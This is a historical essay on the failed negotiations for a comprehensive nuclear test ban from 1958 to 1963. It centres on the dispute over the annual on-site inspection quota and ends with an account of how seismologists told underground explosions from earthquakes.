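# The on-site inspection dispute and the failed comprehensive nuclear test ban of 1963

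## The test ban talks up to autumn 1962

From 1958 to 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate a comprehensive test ban, which would have prohibited nuclear test explosions everywhere, including underground, but they failed to agree on one. Instead, on 5 August 1963 they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but not underground. One of the longest-lasting disputes was over on-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors would visit the site of a suspicious event to find out whether it was a nuclear test. In early 1963 the Americans asked for seven such visits a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered two or three.

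Public pressure for a ban came mainly from fallout. The three countries set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to the National Security Archive (2003), a research institute. The most notorious was the American "Bravo" shot of 1954. Its yield, or explosive energy, was equivalent to 15,000 kilotons of TNT, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to the death of one of them. Scientists also worried about strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in the food supply.

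Governments also wanted a ban to slow the arms race, since a country that cannot test has trouble developing new warheads. A ban would also make it harder for countries without a bomb to develop one. Only four countries had tested a bomb by 1961. President John F. Kennedy said in March 1963 that he could imagine 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and China worried him most. But officials at the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that built American warheads, wanted to continue testing because they thought it kept the United States ahead.

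These aims called for different treaties. A ban on open-air tests would prevent almost all fallout but do much less to slow the arms race, since weapon designers could continue testing underground.

### Why underground tests needed inspectors

An explosion in the open air scatters radioactive debris, which aircraft and ground stations can collect from outside the country responsible. It also sends out sound waves and a radio pulse. A well-sealed underground explosion produces little that distant observers can detect except a tremor, and earthquakes produce tremors too. Seismologists therefore distinguish between detecting a tremor and identifying its cause. They measure the signal's size as a seismic magnitude, on a logarithmic scale, and use it to estimate an explosion's yield. On-site inspections were meant for unidentified events, whose signals seismologists could detect but not classify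 as earthquakes or explosions.

For years the Soviet government had maintained that a test ban needed no international control. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein 1966), which draws on conference records and interviews with participants, recounts that it accepted control posts on Soviet soil on 14 June 1957. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced a unilateral halt to Soviet tests. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that scientists first study whether anyone could police a ban.

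The scientists met in Geneva that summer as the Conference of Experts. They reviewed four detection methods (air sampling, sound, seismic waves and electromagnetic signals) and recommended a network of 170 control posts. They estimated that the network would detect explosions in the air as small as one kiloton and nine out of ten underground explosions of five kilotons or more. They left unclear who would staff the posts and how the organisation in charge would decide which events to inspect on site.

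The technical basis for this was thin, since the American calculations for underground tests relied on a single explosion and no working prototype of the recommended station existed until October 1960. Jacobson and Stein also criticise the decision to commit to one control system so early. More posts can make up for fewer inspections, but negotiators had much less room to trade one for the other once the Soviets treated the experts' report as fixed.

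Eisenhower nonetheless thought the report good enough to act on. On 22 August 1958 he offered to stop testing for a year if the others did the same. All three countries rushed to finish tests before opening a diplomatic conference in Geneva on 31 October. The Soviets exploded two more bombs, on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower then said the United States was free to test again, but it did not, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* The resulting moratorium lasted nearly three years without inspectors.

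### The veto and the quota

In the Geneva talks, the Soviets wanted what amounted to a veto in the international commission that would send out inspectors. They also wanted the host country to supply most of the staff at the control posts. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet Foreign Minister, called inspection an intelligence operation. He had some grounds, since American officials hoped that inspection would open up Soviet society, and the CIA wanted to see behind Soviet secrecy. But the Western side would not accept a veto, because a government that had cheated could use it to block the visit that would expose it.

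Early in 1959, American scientists presented new data suggesting that the experts had underestimated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes, a finding that later proved mistaken. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, worked out the theory of decoupling, by which an underground explosion in a large cavity sends out a much weaker seismic signal. The Soviets refused to reopen the technical basis of the talks.

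The way around the veto was a quota, an agreed maximum number of on-site inspections in one country per year. Eisenhower credited the idea to Harold Macmillan, the British Prime Minister. Jacobson and Stein trace it further back, to a private talk in early 1959 between Fedorov, a scientist in the Soviet delegation, and the British minister David Ormsby-Gore. Fedorov said that his government would find it hard to accept unlimited inspections, and that it would help to know how many there might be. He mentioned figures from about three to more than twenty. The story comes from Ormsby-Gore, who, as a British negotiator, had some interest in attributing the idea to a Soviet scientist, but nothing else in the record contradicts it.

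By 20 February 1959, the day before he arrived in Moscow, Macmillan had himself proposed an annual limit on inspections to Eisenhower. Christian Herter, the acting Secretary of State, drafted a discouraging reply and enclosed it with his *Memorandum From Herter to Eisenhower*. In it he warned that once the West accepted an upper limit, it would come under pressure to go "lower and lower", until the number no longer deterred anyone. Herter planned to give the reply to the British Embassy the following Monday morning, but by then Macmillan had apparently already suggested a limit in Moscow. The American record of Macmillan's later report to Eisenhower, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, places the suggestion on his first evening of talks there, just after he had told Gromyko that the West would never accept a veto. Jacobson and Stein were unsure whether he had failed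 to consult Washington or had overridden it. The two documents together suggest that he consulted Washington but did not wait for its reply.

Khrushchev seemed interested. A few days later Gromyko asked Selwyn Lloyd, the British Foreign Secretary, how many inspections he had in mind, and Lloyd replied "X". In Washington, Macmillan explained the scheme to Eisenhower, a keen golfer, by comparing it to a bisque, a handicap stroke that a player may take whenever he likes.

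Eisenhower was not yet persuaded, and his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* of 13 April 1959 did not mention the quota. He offered the Soviets either a comprehensive ban, if they dropped the veto, or an initial ban on atmospheric tests alone, which would not require automatic on-site inspection. Khrushchev replied on 23 April, rejecting the atmospheric ban because it would let the arms race continue and accepting Macmillan's quota. Semyon Tsarapkin, the chief Soviet negotiator, formally proposed the quota four days later. The Soviet acceptance therefore dates from April. In his letter of mid-May, Khrushchev mostly restated it and also agreed to technical talks on detecting high-altitude tests.

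Under Tsarapkin's plan, each side could request a visit whenever the instruments registered an event that met criteria fixed in advance. An inspection team would then set out without a commission vote, which removed the veto, at least on paper. On 14 May Gromyko told his Western colleagues that the leaders' letters had already laid a basis for ending tests "for all time", as The Press reported in *"Basis Reached" For Nuclear Test Ban* (1959).

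The two sides disagreed about what the inspection quota was for. Khrushchev thought a few inspections would be enough, because the mere possibility of a visit would deter cheating. He therefore saw the size of the quota as a political decision, and Tsarapkin refused to set it as a percentage of unidentified events. Eisenhower's letter to Khrushchev of 5 May 1959 agreed to explore the quota but tied the number to "scientific facts and detection capabilities". More suspicious events require more inspections if the purpose is to sample them, but a few inspections may be enough to deter cheating however many earthquakes there are.

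Washington was also divided. John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed any predetermined quota as unsafe and said the question was a technical one for experts. The State Department supported the idea with reservations and called the question political. Both had a point. Experts could estimate how often the network would miss a test, but somebody still had to decide how much of that risk was acceptable.

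The American delegation in Geneva saw a way to postpone part of the dispute. In *Telegram Supnu 401 From Geneva*, Villard pointed out that the control posts would take time to build, so few events would qualify for inspection in the first two years and the initial number would matter little. He suggested reviewing the quota periodically, with a right to leave the treaty if the parties could not agree on a new figure.

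### Twenty against three

Further technical talks in 1959 ended in deadlock. On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed a phased treaty that would exclude underground tests below a threshold of seismic magnitude until research had improved the means of identifying them. The Soviets rejected this within days, then proposed their own version in March, in which a moratorium would cover the small tests. Over the spring the two sides agreed on that outline but still disagreed about the basis of the quota. An American background paper from these months, which ICAAD publishes as *Geneva Test Ban Negotiations*, rejected any figure that rested on "a purely political decision".

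The negotiators left their leaders to decide how many inspections each country would accept and how long the moratorium on small tests would last. The leaders were to meet in Paris in May 1960, but on 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory. The summit collapsed, and the incident probably made it harder to agree on foreign inspectors.

The two sides proposed competing numbers only after this. A TIME chronology of the talks dates the disagreement to August 1960, when the Soviets offered three inspections a year against an American figure of twenty. These numbers were close to the two ends of the range that Fedorov had mentioned to Ormsby-Gore. The American figure was based on sampling a fifth of the unidentified events that officials expected on Soviet territory in a year, which implies about a hundred events. The Soviets had no comparable calculation for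 their figure, and under their view of the quota they did not need one.

Kennedy took office in January 1961 and kept the talks going. Khrushchev told him that more than three inspections would amount to spying. The Soviets now wanted a three-man body, instead of a single administrator, to run the control organisation. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records Khrushchev's objection that the American plan would subject Soviet defence "to the will of a third party". On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. On 5 September, after three Soviet explosions, Kennedy ordered underground tests. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

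McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, attributes the strain on the moratorium to uncertainty about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing, and competition for public opinion. Verification can hardly have been the only problem, because the Soviet Union, which objected to inspectors, broke the moratorium openly.

When the Geneva conference reconvened on 28 November 1961, the Soviets no longer accepted the control posts or even the three inspections. Tsarapkin argued that general disarmament had to come before any inspection of armaments. Until then, he said, each country could rely on national means of verification, meaning its own instruments and intelligence used from outside the other's territory. The conference broke up in January 1962 after 353 meetings.

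The talks moved in March to the new Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, where eight non-aligned countries sat with five from each bloc. Britain brought a plan with fewer inspections than the American one. Kennedy was inclined to accept it, partly because he expected the Soviets to reject it and take the blame. The Soviets did reject it, and in April Kennedy resumed atmospheric tests in the Pacific. Meanwhile, results from Project Vela, the American research programme on detecting nuclear tests, lowered the estimated number of Soviet earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests, which weakened the case for twenty inspections.

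By the summer, Dean Rusk, Kennedy's Secretary of State, saw no use in haggling over the number of on-site inspections with a government that would accept none. On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain put forward two draft treaties. The comprehensive draft kept internationally supervised control posts and on-site inspections. The limited draft banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and left each country to monitor the others by its own means. The Soviets rejected the comprehensive draft because of the inspectors and the limited draft because it allowed underground tests to continue.

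In September, Soviet and American participants at one of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs met informally, endorsed another device, the automatic seismic station or "black box". This was a sealed, unmanned recorder that would stand on a treaty party's own territory. It would let the Soviets accept foreign instruments without foreign staff.

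## The negotiation over the number, October 1962 to July 1963

Khrushchev could now offer automatic stations. His letter of 28 September, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), noted that Kennedy had called for a serious effort to reach an agreement by 1 January 1963. According to the Office of the Historian, Khrushchev called the scientists' agreement at Pugwash an encouraging sign and mentioned two or three automatic stations. He also proposed signing the limited ban first and adding a five-year moratorium on underground tests.

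Kennedy accepted neither idea. He replied that his scientists thought many more than two or three stations were needed. In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, he objected to the moratorium on the grounds that an agreement on underground tests should not take five years. He also could not justify asking the Senate to approve a treaty that the parties would abandon if they failed to reach that agreement. Khrushchev's plan would have stopped all tests for five years without inspectors, much as the 1958 moratorium had done until the Soviets broke it.

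The Soviets were offering nothing firm on inspections. In August 1962 Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet Deputy Foreign Minister, had told the Americans in Geneva that his government might invite inspectors but would keep "unfettered discretion" to refuse, according to the State Department's *Disto 727 from Geneva, August 16*. He would not accept any wording that obliged Moscow to invite inspectors whenever an international commission asked.

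Both sides had earlier figures to return to. In *Memorandum from Wiesner to President Kennedy, January 25* (1962), Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, called the size of the quota the key issue in the talks. He reminded the president that the Americans had already softened their demand for twenty inspections by offering a sliding scale of twelve to twenty in the summer of 1961. Dean explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963) that the scale kept the old ratio of one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists claimed that their country had no more than 60 such events a year, which would give twelve inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, which could raise the number to twenty.

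The table lists the offers from 1960 until the talks ended. Inspection figures are per year. "Staffed posts" are the control posts, and "automatic" stations are the black boxes. A dash means the government made no new offer on that date.

| Date | US: inspections | US: stations | USSR: inspections | USSR: stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | Staffed posts (19 or 21 in the proposals of these years) | 3 | Staffed posts, in principle |
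| Summer 1961 | 12 to 20, by sliding scale | Staffed posts, as before | 3 | Staffed posts, in principle |
| 28 November 1961 | – | – | None | None under international control |
| August 1962 | An unspecified number, obligatory | Fewer staffed posts than before | By Soviet invitation only | National stations without international supervision |
| September and October 1962 | – | Many more automatic stations than 2 or 3 | – | 2 or 3 automatic |
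| 7 November 1962 | 8 to 10 | 8 to 10 staffed posts | Disputed: none, or 2 or 3 by invitation | 2 or 3 automatic |
| 19 December 1962 | – | – | 2 or 3 | 3 automatic |
| 28 December 1962 | 8 to 10 | More automatic stations, inside the earthquake zones | – | – |
| 7 January 1963 | – | – | 2 or 3 | 3 automatic, 2 of them in new places |
| By March 1963 | 7 | 7 automatic | 2 or 3 | 3 automatic |
| 15 July 1963 | None, for a ban that leaves out underground tests | – | None | – |

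### What Dean told Kuznetsov

In their closing messages of the Cuban missile crisis in late October 1962, both leaders wrote of renewing their efforts on arms control. On 30 October Arthur Dean, who led the American delegation at the Geneva disarmament talks, met Kuznetsov in New York, and the two met again on 7 November. The Soviets later claimed that Dean had told Kuznetsov the United States might accept two to four inspections a year. Dean insisted that the only figure he had named was eight to ten.

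Dean wrote his account on 23 February 1963, after William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told him by telephone that Kuznetsov was repeating the claim in Geneva. Foster gave his own account to the Geneva conference, and its text is in the State Department's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11*. Dean and Foster agreed on the American figure but described Kuznetsov's proposal quite differently.

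According to Dean, Kuznetsov asked him in late October whether the United States could accept two or three stations and two or three inspections by invitation, and Dean answered "emphatically no". Foster told the conference that the two men had discussed the test ban only briefly and in general terms on 30 October, and that Kuznetsov had rejected inspection altogether. Foster said Dean had spoken of "a small number" of inspections without giving a figure.

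Their accounts of 7 November differ in the same way. Dean remembered Kuznetsov reading aloud, in English, a memorandum in which Khrushchev set a maximum of two or three automatic stations and two or three "invitational" inspections. The wording was so hedged that Dean could not tell whether inspectors would have a right to go anywhere. Foster said Kuznetsov's prepared text still excluded any inspection on Soviet territory.

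Dean then explained that the results of Project Vela allowed the Americans to come down somewhat from twelve inspections, to about eight to ten. When he repeated that two or three was unacceptable, Kuznetsov said, on Dean's account, "then there can be no agreement." Dean argued that a quota of two or three would in practice be a quota of one, because the Americans would never dare to use their last inspection with months of the year still to run, and once they had used the first, they would argue endlessly about whether to use another.

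It is unclear whether anyone interpreted at the meetings. According to the Office of the Historian, Dean later said that there had been no interpreter and that the talks were meant to be informal. Foster said that a State Department officer, Alexander Akalovsky, attended both meetings, and Dean mentioned him at the second, along with a Soviet diplomat named Timerbaev. After that meeting, Foster said, Timerbaev asked Akalovsky to go over the numbers with him, repeated "eight to ten" and heard Akalovsky confirm it. So each side had a second person who could check the figures, even if nobody was there as an interpreter. Dean also reported the second conversation to the State Department.

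All of this testimony comes from American officials answering a Soviet accusation. Even so, an honest misunderstanding on 7 November is hard to believe if Timerbaev checked the figure. A misunderstanding on 30 October is more plausible. Foster conceded that Dean had used the word "small", and Dean recalled that Kuznetsov quoted it back to him a week later, which was why Dean decided to be specific. The Soviet government had offered three inspections in 1960, so it could easily have taken a small number to mean about three. The Soviets dated the supposed offer to 30 October.

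But the Soviets did not need to get the figure from Dean. They had offered it before, and if Dean remembered correctly, Kuznetsov brought it up at the first meeting. The evidence does not show whether Khrushchev relied on an early report from New York and missed the correction, or found it convenient to present a concession as accepting an American proposal.

Wiesner may also have hinted at a compromise to a Soviet scientist, which would have given Moscow a second reason to expect flexibility. This unconfirmed story is attributed to Glenn Seaborg, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who wrote *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban*. Wiesner did not mention a hint when he discussed the quota in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner* (1986), though the interviewer did not ask about one. He said that the exact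 number "really didn't matter" and that five would have been a good compromise. Someone with that opinion might well have dropped a hint, but the opinion is not evidence that Wiesner did.

### The letters of December and January

On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev gave up his absolute opposition to inspection. He wrote to Kennedy that, with the Cuban crisis over, the two governments could "solve a far simpler question", nuclear tests. He would accept two or three inspections a year, and he named three places in the Soviet Union for automatic stations. He wanted precautions to keep inspectors from spying on their way to a site, and he implied that they should go only to earthquake regions. For the first time in more than a year, both governments accepted on-site inspection in principle.

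Kennedy's reply is dated 28 December. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), he began by calling the acceptance of inspection encouraging and agreed to any reasonable precaution against spying by inspectors on their way to a site. He then corrected the number, writing that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten inspections, already a large reduction from the earlier American demand for twelve to twenty. He had hoped that the Soviet Union would match this by raising its own old figure of two or three.

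Kennedy saw no concession in the Soviet offer, because Moscow had already offered three inspections in 1960. Khrushchev had refused all inspection since November 1961, so he considered the offer a large concession. Both comparisons were accurate, and each man could reasonably expect the other to move next.

Kennedy also objected to the rest of the offer. He wanted the right to inspect regions without earthquakes too, because an unexplained tremor there would be more suspicious than one in an earthquake zone. He recognised that a suspicious event might occur near a sensitive defence site and thought the two sides could find an arrangement for such cases. He wrote that the three automatic stations would help to detect events but do little to identify them, because all three lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes. He asked for several stations near Kamchatka, on the Pacific coast, and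 several near Tashkent in Central Asia, and suggested that sites in Japan, Pakistan and Afghanistan might reduce the number on Soviet soil.

He dismissed the Pugwash statement that had brought the black box into the talks. He told Khrushchev that the American scientists who signed it had spoken only for themselves and that none of them was a seismologist.

Khrushchev replied on 7 January 1963. He agreed to move two of the three stations, as Kennedy wished, but did not change the number of inspections. He wrote that he still considered inspection unnecessary and had accepted two or three visits a year only to remove the last differences between the two governments. He called this concession "a serious step in your direction". He also agreed to send two diplomats to New York to talk with Foster.

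A quick deal probably became unlikely at that point. Khrushchev had said he made his concession because he believed two to four inspections would satisfy Washington, and he now knew they would not. As Foster later pointed out in Geneva, Kennedy's letter left no doubt about the American figure. The confusion over Dean's remarks can help explain why Khrushchev made the offer when he did, but not why the two sides failed to agree over the next six months.

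Moscow and Washington published the letters on 20 January. An American official called the Soviet offer inadequate but hopeful, according to *Khrushchev Bends on Nuclear Inspections* on Realtime1960s, a blog that retells the news of the period. Publication made both figures public, which must have made it harder for either leader to change his number without his critics noticing.

### Ten meetings and a change of forum

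Foster began meeting Tsarapkin and Nikolai Fedorenko, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, in New York on 14 January. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks lists ten meetings in all, four of them in Washington. Macmillan had asked for Britain to be included, but the Soviets agreed only after the fourth meeting. From then on Ormsby-Gore, now the British ambassador in Washington, or one of his staff took part.

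The diplomats exchanged many technical details. On 16 January Fedorenko gave Foster a list of 73 permanent seismic stations in the Soviet Union. Foster described places in the United States where automatic stations might work well, and later handed over a list of sites the Americans wanted on Soviet territory, with data on background noise. On the last day Tsarapkin produced noise levels for the three Soviet sites. The Soviets also named three places in the United States where they wanted black boxes. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, a blog post based on Seaborg's book, these were next to Los Alamos, Hanford and Savannah River, all centres of the American weapons programme.

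None of this brought the two sides closer on inspections. Foster took care that his suggestions for American stations should not look like a concession. When he read them out, he added that they had no bearing on "the key item in the negotiations", the number of on-site inspections, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. Two days later in Moscow, Gromyko told the American ambassador, Foy Kohler, that he was disappointed by the American approach. The Western diplomats complained that the Soviets would not explain how they thought a verification system should work.

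On 31 January Fedorenko announced that his government was ending the private talks and would continue negotiating at the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which was to meet again on 12 February. This moved the negotiation from a small private group to a public forum of many governments. Officials at Foster's agency judged that the Soviets still wanted a treaty and were hoping the other delegations would press the Americans to lower their demands.

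### Seven against three

On 9 February, Rusk suggested to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the negotiators in Geneva could set aside the number of inspections and make progress on other points, as the American representative told his NATO allies (1963). In the same conversation, Rusk defended the American decision to resume underground tests, saying that the United States could not drift into another unpoliced moratorium.

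The idea was sensible, but Washington had not prepared for it. Three days later, in *Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12*, Wiesner warned one of Foster's colleagues that the United States had no clear position on many of these other points. He wrote that they would determine how the treaty worked, and that the Americans had to settle them quickly to avoid looking uninterested in a treaty.

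The Americans lowered their figure again during these weeks, and by March they were asking for seven inspections. *Towards a Test Ban*, a March 1963 article in The Harvard Crimson, reported that in January they had answered the Soviet offer by asking for ten to twelve. Kennedy's letter, which is better evidence, puts the January figure at eight to ten. The Americans also wanted seven automatic stations, but the Soviets would allow only three.

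The two sides had been seventeen inspections a year apart in 1960 and were now four apart, or five by the lower Soviet figure. Nearly all of the movement had come from the American side, so American officials could fairly claim that they had done most of the compromising. But the Soviets had seen the American figure fall from twenty to seven without raising their own, so they had reason to expect that it would fall further if they waited.

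The Americans attached conditions to their proposal for seven inspections. According to the record of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC), their delegates in Geneva explained that a country wanting to inspect an event would first have to submit data from at least four seismic stations to fix its location, and state that the agreed criteria did not identify the event as natural. The Soviets did not offer a new number in reply.

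The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported in its March newsletter that the Soviets had arrived in Geneva accusing the United States of "frustrating" an agreement after receiving major concessions. After some weeks the American and Soviet co-chairmen sent the test ban back to a subcommittee of the three nuclear powers, and the other delegations moved on to disarmament. The main result in the United States was an intense debate in Congress about whether Kennedy had already conceded too much. On 11 March Foster was still explaining to the conference what Dean had said in New York four months earlier.

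Some American officials were ready to go lower. Kennedy would have considered six inspections, or even five, if the two sides could agree on how to carry them out, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). Later that spring, Wiesner told Kennedy in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)* that the talks had reached "a complete impasse" and that there was no sign the Soviets would accept five or six. He did not know whether Khrushchev had lost interest in a ban, was bargaining hard, or could not go above three for domestic political reasons.

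Wiesner proposed that the United States accept Khrushchev's figure of three inspections a year as an average for the Soviet Union as a whole, and add a separate quota for the remote Kurile Islands, where many of the earthquakes took place. Both quotas would run over five years. He was even more flexible about the automatic stations, which he thought would add little to the detection system and complicate it. Kennedy could accept the Soviet figure of three stations or do without them. On 19 June Wiesner gave a longer version of the plan to Averell Harriman, the veteran diplomat whom Kennedy had chosen to lead the American side in the next round of talks.

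### From the April approach to the Berlin summer

Those talks grew out of a joint approach by Kennedy and Macmillan. On 24 April 1963 Kohler and the British ambassador, Sir Humphrey Trevelyan, took a new proposal to Khrushchev in Moscow. Informed sources cited in NZPA-Reuter's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* said his first reaction was not encouraging. Kennedy told reporters the same day that he was not "overly sanguine" about an agreement.

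The two leaders wanted to send senior representatives to Moscow, bypassing the delegations in Geneva. Khrushchev accepted the visit, although by then he was suspicious of the whole subject. Burr and Montford write that after one failure to agree, he told the British ambassador that the Western scientists who favoured inspection worked for governments "seeking to introduce spies into USSR".

Kennedy announced the discussions on 10 June, in a speech at American University in Washington. He said they would look towards "early agreement on a comprehensive test ban treaty", and a delegate read the passage into the ENDC record soon afterwards. Kennedy also called for reducing Cold War tensions and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt.

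The atmosphere was now better than at any time since December, and the comprehensive ban was officially the purpose of the meeting, but neither leader had changed his number. Seaborg recorded in *Office Diary* (1963) that on the morning of 21 June he met Wiesner, Foster and others in Washington to discuss a series of atmospheric tests for 1964. Fifteen minutes after it ended, several of them were in the Cabinet Room with Kennedy to prepare for the test ban talks. Kennedy had seen an article in *The Economist* and asked whether the British still thought on-site inspections were necessary.

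In his public answer on 2 July, Khrushchev withdrew his consent to inspection and dropped his old demand that any ban be comprehensive. He said a limited ban was possible because it would avoid the dispute over inspectors. Until that spring he had rejected this kind of treaty. Kimball and Boese call his response surprising in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (2003). Both governments could now have a treaty without giving way on the number of inspections, when previously the alternative to a compromise had been no treaty at all.

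Opponents in Washington saw that a treaty was coming. On 9 July General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a White House meeting that the government should study again whether even an atmospheric ban would benefit the United States. Kennedy refused to reopen the question. The next day he instructed Harriman to seek the most comprehensive treaty he could get, and to fall back on the limited ban if the Soviets would not agree to more, as Kennedy expected.

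### Moscow, 15 July to 5 August 1963

At the Moscow talks, negotiations on a comprehensive ban lasted only one meeting, on 15 July, between Khrushchev, Harriman and Lord Hailsham, the British representative. According to Harriman's telegram in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, Khrushchev said he would permit no inspection and was withdrawing the two or three he had offered earlier. He said inspection would be a cover for spying. Kimball and Boese report that he compared American promises not to spy to a cat saying it would eat the mice in a room but leave the bacon.

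Harriman concluded that there was "obviously no use arguing point". He and Hailsham stated for the record that their governments would prefer a comprehensive ban but would agree to a limited one without inspection as a first step. Wiesner's plan for a separate Kurile quota was useless once Khrushchev had withdrawn the national quota. Harriman also had no chance to find out whether Khrushchev would have accepted five inspections.

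The Soviets had probably settled the matter before he arrived. Carl Kaysen, a White House official who travelled with the delegation, recalled that the Americans telephoned the Soviet geophysicists they knew, who would have been needed to discuss underground tests, and that none of them answered. Kaysen was speaking forty years later, and the calls could have gone unanswered for many reasons, but his account agrees with what Khrushchev had said on 2 July.

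The rest went quickly, because most of the text already existed. The Soviets accepted the Western draft of August 1962 except for two clauses, one allowing peaceful nuclear explosions in the three environments if the parties agreed to them, and one setting out a procedure for leaving the treaty. On 17 July the Americans dropped the first clause in return for Soviet acceptance of the second. Khrushchev and Gromyko also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, but Gromyko eventually agreed that the test ban would not depend on it. Harriman stopped pressing for measures against the spread of nuclear weapons when neither Khrushchev nor Gromyko showed interest.

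On 25 July, ten days after the talks began, the negotiators initialled a treaty with no provision for on-site inspection. Rusk, Gromyko and Lord Home, the British Foreign Secretary, signed it in Moscow on 5 August.

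## Telling an underground explosion from an earthquake

From early 1959 until the summer of 1962, the American count of earthquakes in the Soviet Union was far too high. The Americans had based their quota of twenty inspections on the number of unidentified events they expected there, so the overcount made the quota too high as well.

### From detection to identification

Earthquakes and underground explosions both send out several kinds of wave. The fastest, the P-wave, reaches a distant station first, travelling through the Earth's deep interior much as sound travels through air. A seismometer there records it as a wiggle on top of constant background noise, and an analyst can detect the event only if the wiggle is visible above that noise.

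Because a single recording proves little, analysts have to decide which signals at different stations came from the same event, a step called association. About ten earthquakes a day send out waves as large as those of a small nuclear test, according to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, a history of the technical side of the talks. The Atomic Energy Commission had trouble with association after Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada in September 1957 and the first underground explosion to keep all its radioactivity below ground. The commission announced that the furthest station to detect Rainier was only 250 miles (400 kilometres) away. When other scientists protested, it changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres, because of a recording from Alaska. But the Alaskan instrument had recorded numerous signals of about the same size over 24 hours, so the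 recording was weak evidence on its own that the station had detected Rainier.

Analysts locate an event by comparing the times at which the P-wave reached different stations. With enough stations they can also estimate its depth. Location alone is enough to identify most earthquakes, because nobody can bury a bomb tens of kilometres down. In 1983 the seismologist Lynn Sykes and two colleagues found that they could classify 90 per cent of events of magnitude 4.5 or more as earthquakes because they were deeper than 30 kilometres or more than 25 kilometres out to sea.

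The calculation can also go badly wrong, because waves travel at different speeds through the crust in different regions. In December 1961 the Americans exploded a three-kiloton device called Gnome in a salt formation in New Mexico, about 350 metres down. The depth calculated from seismic data was about 130 kilometres, which would have classified the explosion as an earthquake. The estimated position was also wrong. Inspection rules proposed by the Soviets would have let inspectors search 200 square kilometres around it, and the real site lay outside that area. Seismologists can correct for local rock, but they need earlier events in the same region whose true positions they know.

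Analysts measure the event's size by taking the height of the wave on the seismogram, correcting for distance, and converting the result into a magnitude. Correcting for distance is difficult between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from the source, because a layer of the Earth's mantle in which waves travel more slowly spreads them out, leaving a "shadow zone" of weak signals.

Identification was the hardest step, and until 1963 experts relied almost entirely on the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the ground should first move up at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground should first move down at some stations. One clear downward first movement therefore rules out an explosion. If every station records an upward one, the event remains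 suspicious, because there may have been no stations in the places where the ground first moved down.

Identifying an explosion by the direction of the first P-wave movement fails for small events, because the wave often grows gradually out of the noise and nobody can tell which way the trace moved first. The weaker the event, the more stations miss the first movement. Small earthquakes are also much more common than large ones, so the method fails where there are the most events to classify. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* passed on an early assessment that the American instruments around the Soviet Union could detect underground explosions of ten kilotons or more with 90 to 100 per cent certainty, but could not identify them.

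First motion was also easy to fake. At most stations, anyone could make an upward movement appear as a downward one on the record by switching a few wires. Western experts therefore rejected a network in which the Soviet Union would run its own stations.

### From magnitude to yield

In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, gave Congress figures that apparently rested on this formula:

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y

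The formula m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y relates an underground explosion's magnitude, m, to its yield in kilotons, Y, with the logarithm to base 10. The American proposal of February 1960 would have banned underground tests of magnitude 4.75 or more. By this formula, magnitude 4.75 corresponds to a yield of about 19 kilotons, so American officials described the threshold as 19 or 20 kilotons. An error of only 0.2 in the magnitude doubles or halves the calculated yield.

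In 1960 the Americans thought a threshold of magnitude 4.75 would let the Soviets test up to 20 kilotons. Later measurements lowered that figure. A 1981 formula for wet tuff, a soft volcanic rock at the Nevada test site, gives about 10 kilotons for the same magnitude. A 1992 formula for the main Soviet test site, which the Soviets later developed in eastern Kazakhstan, gives only 2.5, so the threshold would have limited tests there to about an eighth of what the Americans expected. The yields differ because some kinds of rock turn more of the explosion's energy into seismic waves, and because the waves weaken less on their way out of some regions than others.

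On 3 March 1960 Soviet scientists fired 660 tons of TNT in an underground chamber in Kirgizia, in Central Asia. They told the Americans that the waves were as strong as those from a five-kiloton explosion under the same conditions as Rainier. Albert Latter, the RAND physicist behind decoupling, would not believe this without more details. Richards and Zavales would expect a magnitude of about 4.5 for both explosions, so the Soviet scientists were right.

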